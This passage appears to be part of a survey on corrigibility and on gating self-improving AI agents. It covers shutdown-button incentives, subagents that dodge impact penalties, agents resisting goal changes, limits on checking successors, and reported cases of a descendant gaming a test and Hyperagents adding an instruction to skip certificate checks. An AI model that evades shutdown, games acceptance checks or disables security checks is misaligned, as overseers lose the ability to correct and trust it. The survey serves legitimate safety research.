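| First action | U_N without a press | Chance of a press | Expected utility, reward 0 | Reward 10 | Reward 20 |
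|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 10 | 50% | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Hide the button | 9 | 10% | 8.1 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| Provoke a press | 9 | 90% | 0.9 | 9.9 | 18.9 |

With a reward of 0, the agent does best by hiding the button, and with a reward of 20 it does best by provoking a press. Soares and colleagues prove that any sufficiently low reward makes hiding the button the best choice, and any sufficiently high reward makes provoking a press the best choice. They avoid both problems by setting the reward to the most the agent could get without a press, which is 10 here.

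This is a simple case of *utility indifference*. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. An ordinary AI would try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, so Armstrong considers making the AI indifferent to whether the detonator is pressed. In the general method, after a press the agent receives compensation that depends on its first action and makes the press worth exactly what the agent would have expected without one.

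To test the fourth requirement, suppose the agent's first action is to build a robot that will do its work. A robot with a radio receiver obeys the button and produces a U_N of 9.9. A robot without a receiver is slightly cheaper and produces a U_N of 10, but ignores the button. The chance that the button is pressed is 50% whichever robot the agent builds.

| What the agent gets after a press | Robot with receiver | Robot without receiver |
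|---|---|---|
| 10 if the agent itself shuts down | 9.95 | 10 |
| 10 if the agent and the robot both shut down, otherwise 0 | 9.95 | 5 |
| Full compensation | 9.9 | 10 |

In the first row, the agent leaves out the receiver, because the reward doesn't depend on what the robot does. Including the robot in the definition of shutdown solves this problem, as the second row shows, unless the agent thinks that the chance of a press is below about 1%. The definition also has to cover every machine that the agent might build.

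With full compensation, the agent again has no reason to fight the button or to make sure that it works, however likely a press is. If the robot can't be stopped, a press goes badly, but the compensation rises to make up the difference. The agent is equally indifferent to keeping the shutdown routine in its own code, so it would gain by deleting the routine if that freed a little memory.

Arbital's encyclopaedia entry *Utility indifference* lists three aims for this line of research. The AI should want to preserve its switch even when it can modify itself, it should not want to prevent the switch from being pressed, and it should not want to cause a press. Compensation achieves the last two aims, but it doesn't make the AI want to preserve the switch or make it pass the switch on to a successor.

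### Limits on an agent's power

Perhaps designers can limit successors indirectly, without defining what a successor is. An *impact measure* penalises an agent for changing the world too much, and building a powerful machine would seem to count as a large change. One such measure, *attainable utility preservation*, bases the penalty on how well the agent could achieve some auxiliary goal if it tried, and how far this differs from a baseline, such as the world in which the agent had done nothing. An agent that becomes much better at achieving the auxiliary goal has gained power, so the measure penalises it.

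In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, a post from February 2020, Armstrong argues that a subagent can undermine such a penalty. The penalty depends on what the agent itself could do, including what it could order a subagent to do. If the agent gives up control, the subagent's abilities no longer add to the penalty, even though the subagent is just as powerful. A penalty intended to keep power low can therefore favour a subagent that nobody controls.

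An agent can also reduce the penalty without creating a subagent, by restricting its own later choices, since the penalty is based on its future options. Armstrong says this turns a limit on what the agent is able to do into a weaker limit on what it actually does.

Measuring the joint power of the agent and its subagents instead would require a definition of a subagent, and Armstrong doubts that anyone can give one in advance. He compares a very simple subagent, which only moves in a straight line, to a rolling boulder. We can ask what a robot could achieve if it pursued the auxiliary goal, but the question makes no sense for a boulder, whose path depends on its momentum. Armstrong sees no clear difference between that and a subagent whose path depends on its programming.

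A penalty with a fixed baseline still partly constrains the subagent, because actually bringing about the auxiliary outcome can count against the agent. Armstrong finds that this restriction can disappear when the baseline is reset at every step. Penalties for losing power are harder to evade under a fixed baseline. If an agent gives its only means of movement to an independent subagent, it can no longer reach the auxiliary goal itself, so it is penalised. Penalising gains and losses together leaves fewer loopholes, particularly with many auxiliary goals. Armstrong expects a capable agent to find some anyway, because he found several himself, but his worked examples are all set in a small grid world.

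Designers can also compare the state of the world directly with a fixed baseline instead of measuring the agent's power. A change then counts whether the agent or a subagent caused it, so handing the work to a subagent no longer helps. But changes made by people may count too, which could give the agent a reason to interfere with them.

### Goals that survive self-modification

Another approach is to give the agent a reason to keep its goal. Whether it has one depends on how it values its future. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 each time it says yes to chocolate, and expects ten more questions. It can edit itself to receive a reward of 3 for every question, whatever it answers, after which it will always answer no. The edit also saves computing time worth 0.1.

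- If the agent counts the rewards that its future self will receive, the edit is worth about 30 and keeping its code is worth 10. It makes the edit.
- If it uses its present reward function but assumes that its future self will still say yes, both options give 10 from chocolate. It makes the edit for the extra 0.1.
- If it uses its present reward function and correctly predicts its future answers, the edit is worth 0.1 and keeping its code is worth 10. It refuses the edit.

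Tom Everitt and colleagues compared these three kinds of valuation in 2016. Fallenstein and Soares say that AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, relies on the assumption in the second case, that its future versions will choose the best actions. In Orseau and Ring's formula, the utility function stays fixed while the policies change, as in the third case.

The third agent keeps its goal but would resist correction. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that maximises U has an incentive to stop its programmers from replacing U, even if it knows that they meant to give it a different goal. It would want its successors to resist too. Preserving the agent's goal therefore doesn't ensure that its successors keep an off switch, because the agent has no reason to pass the switch on unless its goal includes it.

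*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) proposes a safety layer that can be added to any utility-maximising agent and is meant to counteract the agent's incentive to resist changes to its goals. Holtman proves that the layer works in a large set of "non-hostile" universes, and finds that the agent acquires an incentive to protect key parts of it. Utility indifference doesn't give agents this incentive. The proofs don't extend to hostile universes, where outside forces may be strong enough to break the layer, and Holtman leaves open how an agent should behave after a successful attack.

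### Agents that spawn agents

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) includes the creation of new agents in its model. The agent's utility is a weighted sum of five terms. In order of decreasing weight, they reward deferring to a human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact and doing the task. The weights differ enough that success at the task can't make up for a failure of deference, truthfulness or caution.

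The agent plays a game that lasts a fixed number of rounds, T. In each round it can act at once, propose an action and wait for approval, or shut down. One of its actions, *spawn*, starts a new agent from given source code, neural weights or a prompt. Nayebi's definition of a corrigible agent has a clause for each of these requirements:

- It shuts down on request.
- It doesn't interfere with the switch or increase the expected loss of human control.
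- Every agent it spawns satisfies these three clauses in all future rounds.
- Subject to the first three clauses, it pursues its task.

The clause about spawned agents is recursive, but the recursion ends because a new agent always has fewer rounds left than its parent. The least and greatest fixed points are therefore the same, so the designers don't have to choose between them.

Nayebi's Theorem 3 bounds the probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or takes a step with too much impact. It doesn't show that the agent would choose to pass on its values, because Nayebi defines spawning so that every new agent inherits them. This is a reasonable engineering rule, but it means that Nayebi assumes the fourth requirement of Soares and colleagues instead of deriving it.

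Two other features of the model leave out difficult cases. Shutdown moves the entire game, including all spawned agents, into a final state that never changes, so the model can't represent a subagent that keeps running after someone presses the button. Inheritance applies only to the spawn action, but Nayebi lists "write" as another possible action, and an agent could use it to save a program that somebody else later runs. Requiring human approval gives some protection, provided the human recognises what the program is.

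The theorem allows for errors in the learned values and in the agent's planning. If ε is their combined size, the bound is:

> probability of a failure ≤ ε · C · (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹)

C gets smaller as the gaps between the weights grow. The discount factor, γ, is how much the agent values a reward one round later. The proof compares each bad choice with a safe one. The immediate gain from the safe choice has to exceed the most that the agent could lose in later rounds, which is 2Bγ/(1 − γ). B is at least the sum of the four safety weights.

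Nayebi's appendix allows γ up to 1/3 in the best case, but this condition requires γ to be below 1/9 when the failure concerns impact. In that case, the safe choice gains at most α₄, the weight of the low-impact term. Since α₄ is the smallest of the four safety weights, B is more than 4α₄. So α₄ has to exceed 8α₄γ/(1 − γ), which gives the limit of 1/9. Nayebi proposes clipping rewards when γ is too high, but clipping the task reward doesn't help here because the limit depends only on the safety weights.

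An agent with such a low γ gives the next round less than a ninth of the weight it gives the present one. The bound also weakens quickly. With γ below 1/9, the sum in brackets is over 7,000 after five rounds, so the errors have to be tiny for the theorem to guarantee anything. The bound applies to a single agent, and each agent which that agent spawns adds its own chance of failure.

### When someone else changes the agent

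Inheritance doesn't protect against an attacker who overwrites the agent's values, since the attacker doesn't use the spawn action. Nayebi therefore asks whether anyone could check an arbitrary agent after such an attack. He proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. For any computer program, you can build an agent that runs the program and violates corrigibility if the program stops. A perfect checker could then determine, for every program, whether it ever stops, which Turing proved impossible. Nayebi extends the result to agents and checkers that share an oracle, so a device like the one in the chocolate problem wouldn't remove the difficulty.

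The result concerns a checker that has to judge every agent correctly, but a parent choosing a successor can refuse the ones it can't judge, as Prover does. Nayebi mentions restricting the class of agents but considers this unlikely in practice. That restriction isn't possible for an agent that an attacker has already modified.

Nayebi then looks at a finite horizon, where an agent counts as safe if it has no chance of a violation in its first H steps. If each step has finitely many possible outcomes, a computer can check this by going through every possible run. That takes far too long for most systems, since even two outcomes per step give about 10³⁰ runs after 100 steps. Nayebi claims that a randomised test can do it in time that grows only as a power of the size of the problem. The test samples runs, adds noise to protect private data, and accepts the agent if the average rate of violations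 is below 1/4.

The definition of safety requires a zero chance of a violation, which this test doesn't establish. An agent that commits a violation in one run out of ten will usually pass. More samples and a lower threshold would help, but even without added noise, a thousand runs without a violation show only that the rate is probably below about 0.3%. An agent that commits a violation once in a million runs would almost certainly pass.

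The horizon also limits which successors the test can cover. If the agent creates another agent at step H − 1, the test covers at most one step of the new agent's behavior. A successor that obeys the off switch until step H and ignores it afterwards passes even an exact check of every run.

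## What a check on proposed successors can establish

In the chocolate problem, each program judges its own successors. Many systems that modify themselves instead use a separate *gate*, a procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed modification. The gate can be a test suite or a reward model (a neural network trained to score outputs). If no successor can change or bypass the gate, designers don't have to worry about a successor with a lax criterion, because every later proposal has to pass the same gate. They still need to know which proposals the gate accepts. A gate also has to answer in finite time, and Prover can do that only with its oracle.

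### A candidate that does the opposite

*The Self-Improvement Problem* treats agents as programs and scores each one. A program scores 1 if it halts with output 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. A proposed successor is an improvement if it scores higher than the current agent. The gate takes the source code of both as input and always halts with a verdict.

Suppose the current agent scores 0, and someone proposes a program that works as follows:

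1. Run the gate on the proposal to replace the current agent with this very program.
2. If the gate accepts, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects, output 1.

This program scores 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it, so the gate either wrongly admits it or wrongly refuses an improvement. The first step requires the program to refer to its own source code, which Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees is possible. Since the gate always halts, so does the program. Every gate that always halts therefore gets at least one proposal wrong.

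The same argument applies to the chocolate question. Let Contrarian be a program that accepts no successors and runs the gate on itself, then refuses chocolate if the gate admits it and accepts chocolate if the gate rejects it. Any gate that always halts will misjudge Contrarian, either admitting it although it refuses chocolate or rejecting it although it is a winner.

Prover's oracle doesn't help if Contrarian can use it too. Contrarian then says yes exactly when PA doesn't prove that Contrarian is a winner, so "Contrarian is a winner" behaves like the Gödel sentence, which asserts its own unprovability. If PA is sound, it doesn't prove this sentence, so Prover refuses Contrarian even though Contrarian says yes to chocolate and is a winner.

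The argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as some program scores higher than another. As the paper acknowledges, the result is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, by which no program can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. Nayebi's undecidability result for corrigibility is of the same kind. The new argument goes further because it includes a method for constructing a specific candidate that defeats a given gate.

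A gate that requires a proof in a sound system avoids wrongful admissions, but the paper shows that it misses infinitely many improvements. A proposal is an improvement only if the current agent scores 0. The agent may score 0 by running forever, which no finite computation can confirm in general, so no program can list all the improvements. If the gate missed only finitely many, a program could list them all by listing every pair of agent and proposal that the gate accepts and adding the missed ones.

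This makes Schmidhuber's admission about unprovable improvements more precise, but the theorem doesn't show whether the gate rejects only oddities like Contrarian or also rejects successors that matter, such as an exact copy of the agent.

### Searching, tossing coins and hiding the gate

Perhaps a gate doesn't have to judge every proposal correctly. Designers could instead ask for a procedure that searches an endless list of proposals and returns one improvement if the list contains any. The procedure would be allowed to read the source code of the program that generates the list.

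*The Self-Improvement Problem* proves that this is impossible too. The first entry on the list is a candidate that runs the search procedure on this same list. It outputs 0 if the procedure returns it, and 1 otherwise. Every other entry is the current agent, which scores 0. If the procedure returns the candidate, the candidate scores 0 and is not an improvement. If the procedure returns anything else, or nothing, the candidate scores 1 and the procedure has missed an improvement.

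Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a gate tosses coins, accepts every improvement with probability at least 2/3, and accepts anything else with probability at most 1/3. If the gate halts however the coins land, a computer can go through every possible sequence of tosses and calculate the exact probability that the gate accepts a given proposal. A second gate could then accept a proposal exactly when this probability is at least 1/2. The second gate would toss no coins and make no errors. No such gate can exist, so the first gate can't exist either.

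If the designers hide the gate's code, nobody outside can write the candidate that defeats it, but that candidate still exists. A proposer may also learn to predict the gate's verdicts from earlier ones. Giving the gate a memory doesn't solve the problem, because in any given memory state it is an ordinary gate that some candidate defeats. The construction fails if proposals can't depend on the gate in any way, but the paper describes this as a strong restriction. The theorems also don't apply to a gate that consults a person, though this is no evidence that the person's judgement is reliable.

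### Checks with a time limit

The impossibility results depend on programs having no limit on their running time. Suppose instead that the gate allows each program T steps, considers a fixed number of proposals and limits the time for generating each one. It can then run every candidate and return the first that scores higher than the current agent within T steps. This search always halts and, if every proposal is generated in time, makes no errors about how programs score within T steps.

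The candidate that does the opposite is no longer a problem, because it would have to run the whole search. That takes more than T steps, so the candidate can't finish in time and its timed score is 0. The limits don't have to be constants, as long as the gate can calculate them before it starts. The method also works for agents that interact with an environment, provided that there are finitely many actions and observations, the number of rounds is fixed, computation at each step is capped, and the gate can calculate the probabilities and rewards exactly as fractions.

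But the timed score may not be the one the designers care about. *The Self-Improvement Problem* constructs a series of updates in which the timed score rises at every step while the true score falls. With ten tasks, it works like this:

| Version | Correct in time | Correct but late | Wrong | Timed score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| After 1 update | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
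| After 3 updates | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| After 5 updates | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update makes the agent fast at one task but makes it fail another that it used to solve slowly. The gate counts late answers as wrong, so it accepts all five updates, and the agent ends up solving half as many tasks as before. No version of the agent runs the gate or tries to deceive it.

The paper recommends periodically repeating the evaluation with a longer limit. In this example, a long enough limit would reveal the loss after the first update. The paper leaves open how quickly such losses could build up if the proposer adapted to the schedule of longer evaluations.

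### Two conditions on error rates

A gate that sometimes makes mistakes may still be good enough if its mistakes become rare quickly. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, considers an endless series of proposals and two error rates. The *false-acceptance rate* δₙ is the probability that the gate accepts proposal n if it is harmful. The *true-acceptance rate* TPRₙ is the probability that the gate accepts it if it is safe. Scrivens requires both of the following:

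> δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite.
>
> TPR₁ + TPR₂ + TPR₃ + … is infinite.

The condition on δ limits wrongful admissions over the whole series, and the condition on TPR rules out gates that avoid harm by eventually refusing nearly everything.

A constant false-acceptance rate fails the condition, however small it is, because errors accumulate, as in Yudkowsky's example of a thousand rewrites. Suppose instead that δₙ = 1/(n + 1)², which gives rates of 25%, 11%, 6.25% and so on, with a sum of about 0.64. Even if every proposal is harmful, the chance of never admitting one is exactly one half, provided the errors are independent. These rates meet the condition, though few designers would be happy with a one-half chance of admitting a harmful successor.

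The conditions can conflict. Suppose the gate's decision on each proposal depends on a single number, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 1 for safe proposals and 0 for harmful ones. The best gate accepts proposals above some threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the false-acceptance rate but also rejects more safe proposals. With δₙ = 1/(n + 1)², the true-acceptance rates add up to only about 4, so even if every proposal were safe, the gate would accept about four of them on average, however long it ran.

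Scrivens proves a general version. At each step n, the true-acceptance rate TPRₙ is at most C · δₙ^β, where β is less than 1 and C depends on how the two kinds of proposal overlap. If δₙ falls at least as fast as a constant divided by nᵖ, for some p greater than 1, and the overlap is large enough, one can choose β so that pβ is also greater than 1. The true-acceptance rates then have a finite sum.

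"Impossibility" is too strong a word for the general case, because the conflict can disappear if the false-acceptance rate falls more slowly. The rates 1/(n · (ln n)²), from n = 3 onwards, still have a finite sum, but the theorem doesn't cover them. Scrivens concedes that the best classifier may meet both conditions at such rates, and in the bell-curve example it does. There the true-acceptance rate exceeds the false-acceptance rate by a factor that grows faster than any power of ln n, so the true-acceptance rates have an infinite sum.

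A more useful result for designers concerns a finite number of proposals. Suppose the false-acceptance rates may add up to at most 1. In the bell-curve example, the best strategy is to divide this total equally among the proposals:

| Number of proposals | False-acceptance rate for each | True-acceptance rate for each | Average number accepted if all are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 9.2% | 9.2 |
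| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.8% | 18.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.33% | 32.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0087% | 87.2 |

No schedule of error rates, including the slow one, can exceed these figures. An agent that makes a million safe proposals gets at most 87 of them accepted on average. The result depends heavily on how well the gate distinguishes safe proposals from harmful ones. For 500 proposals, doubling the distance between the averages for the two kinds raises the maximum from about 15 to 95. The conflict doesn't arise if safe and harmful proposals don't overlap at all, or if the designers allow only modifications from a set they have already checked.

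### Staying close to a safe version

Scrivens also describes a gate that meets both conditions. Suppose a neural network steers a robot, and its path in every test scenario stays at least a distance m from the nearest obstacle. Suppose also that changing the network's parameters by x moves the path by at most L · x. Then every network whose parameters are within m/L of the original's is safe in those scenarios, and the gate only has to measure how far the parameters have moved. In one test m was 0.326 and L was 44.57, so the gate accepted changes smaller than about 0.0073.

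If L is correct, this gate never admits a harmful network. It also accepts a constant share of sufficiently small changes, so its true-acceptance rates have an infinite sum. An infinite sum doesn't guarantee progress, because the gate can accept small changes forever while the network stays in the same small region. When Scrivens searched for the best network within one region, performance improved by about 3%. To go further, the designers have to run the full safety test on a new network and draw a new region around it.

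The difference between verification, which this gate uses, and classification is less sharp than Scrivens suggests. Scrivens concludes that safety gates should use verification because classification faces a mathematical limit, but the theorem assumes that any set of networks with some chance of containing a safe proposal also has some chance of containing a harmful one. This may be true for a gate that uses only a few summary numbers for each network, but it is false for one that uses all the parameters, because the region around the safe network contains no harmful ones. A classifier that uses all the parameters could in principle learn the same region.

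*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) reports companion experiments that tested eighteen classifiers on a 240-parameter network that steers a simulated robot around three obstacles. None met the two conditions. One classifier, trained only once, accepted on average 37% of harmful proposals and 42% of safe ones. Another, retrained every 50 proposals, refused everything after proposal 42. These were clearly poor gates, but a finite run can't show that a sum is infinite, and the experiment doesn't rule out a classifier whose threshold rises over time.

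The distance gate accepted all 500 proposed changes in its own test, and none were harmful. But those changes were about 30 times smaller than the ones the classifiers were given. The gate would accept fewer than one in a million changes of that larger size.

Moving the region repeatedly improved a simulated robot arm's performance over ten rounds without a wrongful admission. When Scrivens added obstacles, one of five runs produced 6 wrongful admissions in 400 checks. A correct upper bound on L would have prevented them, but the gate relied on an estimate.

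Scrivens then applied the method to 200 training steps of Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters. The gate accepted most steps by distance alone and ran a safety test on the others. With a test of 10 prompts, the model passed all 42 times. With a test of 50 prompts, it failed 20 out of 49 times, and the final model failed too. The share of steps accepted by distance hardly changed, which Scrivens takes as evidence that the method works with any safety test. The failures matter more to someone relying on the gate, because being close to a version that passed the test means little if the test misses most problems.

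### Better search or wider acceptance

After an update, an agent may get more of its proposals past a gate because it has become better at finding proposals the gate would always have accepted, or because the gate now accepts proposals it used to reject. The coverage has changed only in the second case.

*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) distinguishes two sets of tasks. An agent's *native reach* is the set for which the check would accept some solution under the agent's default permissions. Its *closure frontier* is the set for which the check would accept some solution under any permissions the current rules allow. Neither set depends on how likely the agent is to find a solution.

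Lu's experiment uses small programs that combine true-or-false inputs. With four inputs, one operator combines the first two, another combines the last two, and a top operator combines the results. Each operator can be AND, OR or XOR (which is true if exactly one of its inputs is true), and all start as AND. The agent has to change operators until the program matches a hidden target. The checker compares the program with the target on every possible input, so it never accepts a wrong program. If the program fails, the checker returns an input on which it fails.

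One search method ignores these failures and tries the candidates in order. The other skips any candidate that would fail on an input the checker has already returned. Lu compared the two methods in 36,864 pairs of runs:

| Inputs | Operators the agent may change | Targets it can match | Average checks without feedback | Average checks with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Bottom row | 9 | 5 | 2.94 |
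| 4 | All | 27 | 14 | 4.27 |
| 8 | Bottom row | 81 | 41 | 5.56 |
| 8 | All | 2,187 | 1,094 | 10.42 |

In the last row, feedback cuts the number of checks by a factor of about 100 but adds no targets. Computing time falls by less, because the agent still has to work through the candidates it skips.

Permissions can also change without widening the frontier. By default, the agent may change only one operator in the bottom row, so its native reach is three targets. If the default lets it change the whole bottom row, its native reach with eight inputs grows to 81 targets. The frontier stays the same because the old rules already allowed these permissions.

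Allowing the top operator to change widens the frontier of targets that can be matched. For example, the target "(first and second) or (third and fourth)" is true when the first two inputs are true and the last two are false. AND, OR and XOR all give false when both inputs are false, so the operator for the last two inputs gives false. A top operator fixed at AND then also gives false, so no search method can match this target under the old rules.

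Lu proves that if a new version can solve a task beyond the old frontier, each solution either uses something that the old rules didn't permit or passes the new check but would have failed the old one. In the chocolate problem, a faster proof search lets Counter reach its verdicts sooner without changing them, whereas Counter⁺ has a stronger theory and accepts Hedger, which Counter refuses.

Wider acceptance is an improvement only if the check remains reliable, since a check that accepts everything has the widest frontier. Lu's definitions therefore require every accepted solution to be correct. If a check involves chance and errs at most a third of the time on each case, designers can make it more reliable without changing what it accepts by taking a majority vote of independent runs. With N runs, the error rate is at most e^(−N/18), which is about 0.4% for 101 runs. Asking the same AI judge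 101 times doesn't give this guarantee, because the judge may make the same mistake every time.

The experiment uses no neural networks and only two program sizes, so it can't show how often real agents improve in one way or the other. Lu also treats choosing a successor as a separate problem. A higher benchmark score supports the choice only if the tests are fresh and the designers allow for differences between the tests and the successor's actual work.

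### Showing that the checker can fail

A faulty gate can look reliable for a long time if nobody proposes anything harmful. Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, tries to prevent this in Antahkarana, a software system for running AI agents. Each new feature must pass tests that Soni writes before the feature exists, and every release must also pass all the earlier tests. The tests protect a small set of *invariants*, properties that must hold in every release. The most important is that an agent can't act without a single-use token, which a control component issues only after approving that action.

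Soni checks this invariant on a simplified model of the system with 291 reachable states. A program visits every state and looks for a violation. To show that the program would notice one, Soni also gives it deliberately broken models:

- One lets an action go ahead without a token. The checker finds a violation in 4 steps.
- One lets an agent act after its supervisor has stopped it. The checker finds a violation in 8 steps.
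- One lets an agent use the same token twice. The checker finds a violation in 5 steps.

If a later change to the checker makes it miss any of these faults, the release fails. This test complements vacuity detection, which alters the requirement instead of the system.

Testing the criteria on broken models would have exposed some of the faulty ones for chocolate. A single test on Refuser exposes Presumer. A criterion that checks only Y's answer to chocolate passes that test but fails one on Sponsor, so the designers need broken examples that fail after more than one generation. But they can only include faults they have thought of.

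Soni followed the system through six further releases. The test suite grew from 122 to 563 tests, while the original invariants stayed the same. One release added three features without needing any new invariants. A later release lets the system change its own capabilities through a gate that it can't edit. The gate adopts a change only if it raises independently verified accuracy and withstands a set of attacks, and anyone running the system can undo each change in one step. In a trial with a small language model, accuracy rose from 20% to 70%. The gate rejected one change that only made the model more confident and another that made it less accurate.

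All these results come from Soni's tests of Soni's own system, and Soni calls this the fundamental limitation of the work. An open challenge for outside attackers was not complete when the paper came out. The exhaustive check covers the simplified model, not the running code or the parts that learn, and the paper describes it for only three of the six core invariants. The invariants survived six releases, which is useful evidence but doesn't prove that they will survive the next one.

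Under one of the rules, the system may make its own policy stricter, but only a person may approve making it looser. The drawback is that without such approval, the set of actions the policy permits can only shrink, just as the set of acceptable successors does in a line that starts from Narrower.

### Benchmark tests in place of proof

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) keep Schmidhuber's idea of an agent that rewrites its own code, but use coding tests instead of a proof that each change is beneficial. They argue that in practice nobody can prove whether most changes to an AI system are beneficial. For example, a new tool might help one language model but hinder another.

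Their system starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The language model stays fixed, and the agent rewrites the code around it. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
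3. It adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent takes a set of coding tests. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

A new agent can join the archive without scoring higher than its parent. Every agent in the archive keeps some chance of becoming a parent, because a poor version may later lead to a good one. The system therefore rejects very few agents, while a proof-based criterion would have rejected nearly all of them. The test scores mainly influence how often each agent reproduces.

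Over 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The score on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The system did worse when Zhang and colleagues removed the archive or had the original agent make all the modifications.

The design assumes that an agent that scores higher on coding tests is also better at improving itself. This is plausible, since rewriting its own code is a coding task, but the scores don't show whether a new agent is safe. Zhang and colleagues relied on isolated environments and human oversight for safety. In one case, a descendant passed a test without doing what the test was meant to measure.

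The agents can't change how the system selects parents or maintains the archive. Later systems give agents more control over the improvement process. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that produces their modifications. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's descendants are as a group. This measure is closer to the definition of a winner, which also depends on the whole line of successors, but it measures performance instead of safety.

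Experience with these systems suggests that bad tests can do lasting damage. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, cite work in which acceptance scores rose while correctness by an outside measure fell, much as in the example with ten tasks. They also describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, in which some benchmark tasks used security certificates that no trusted authority had signed. The system responded by adding a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark.
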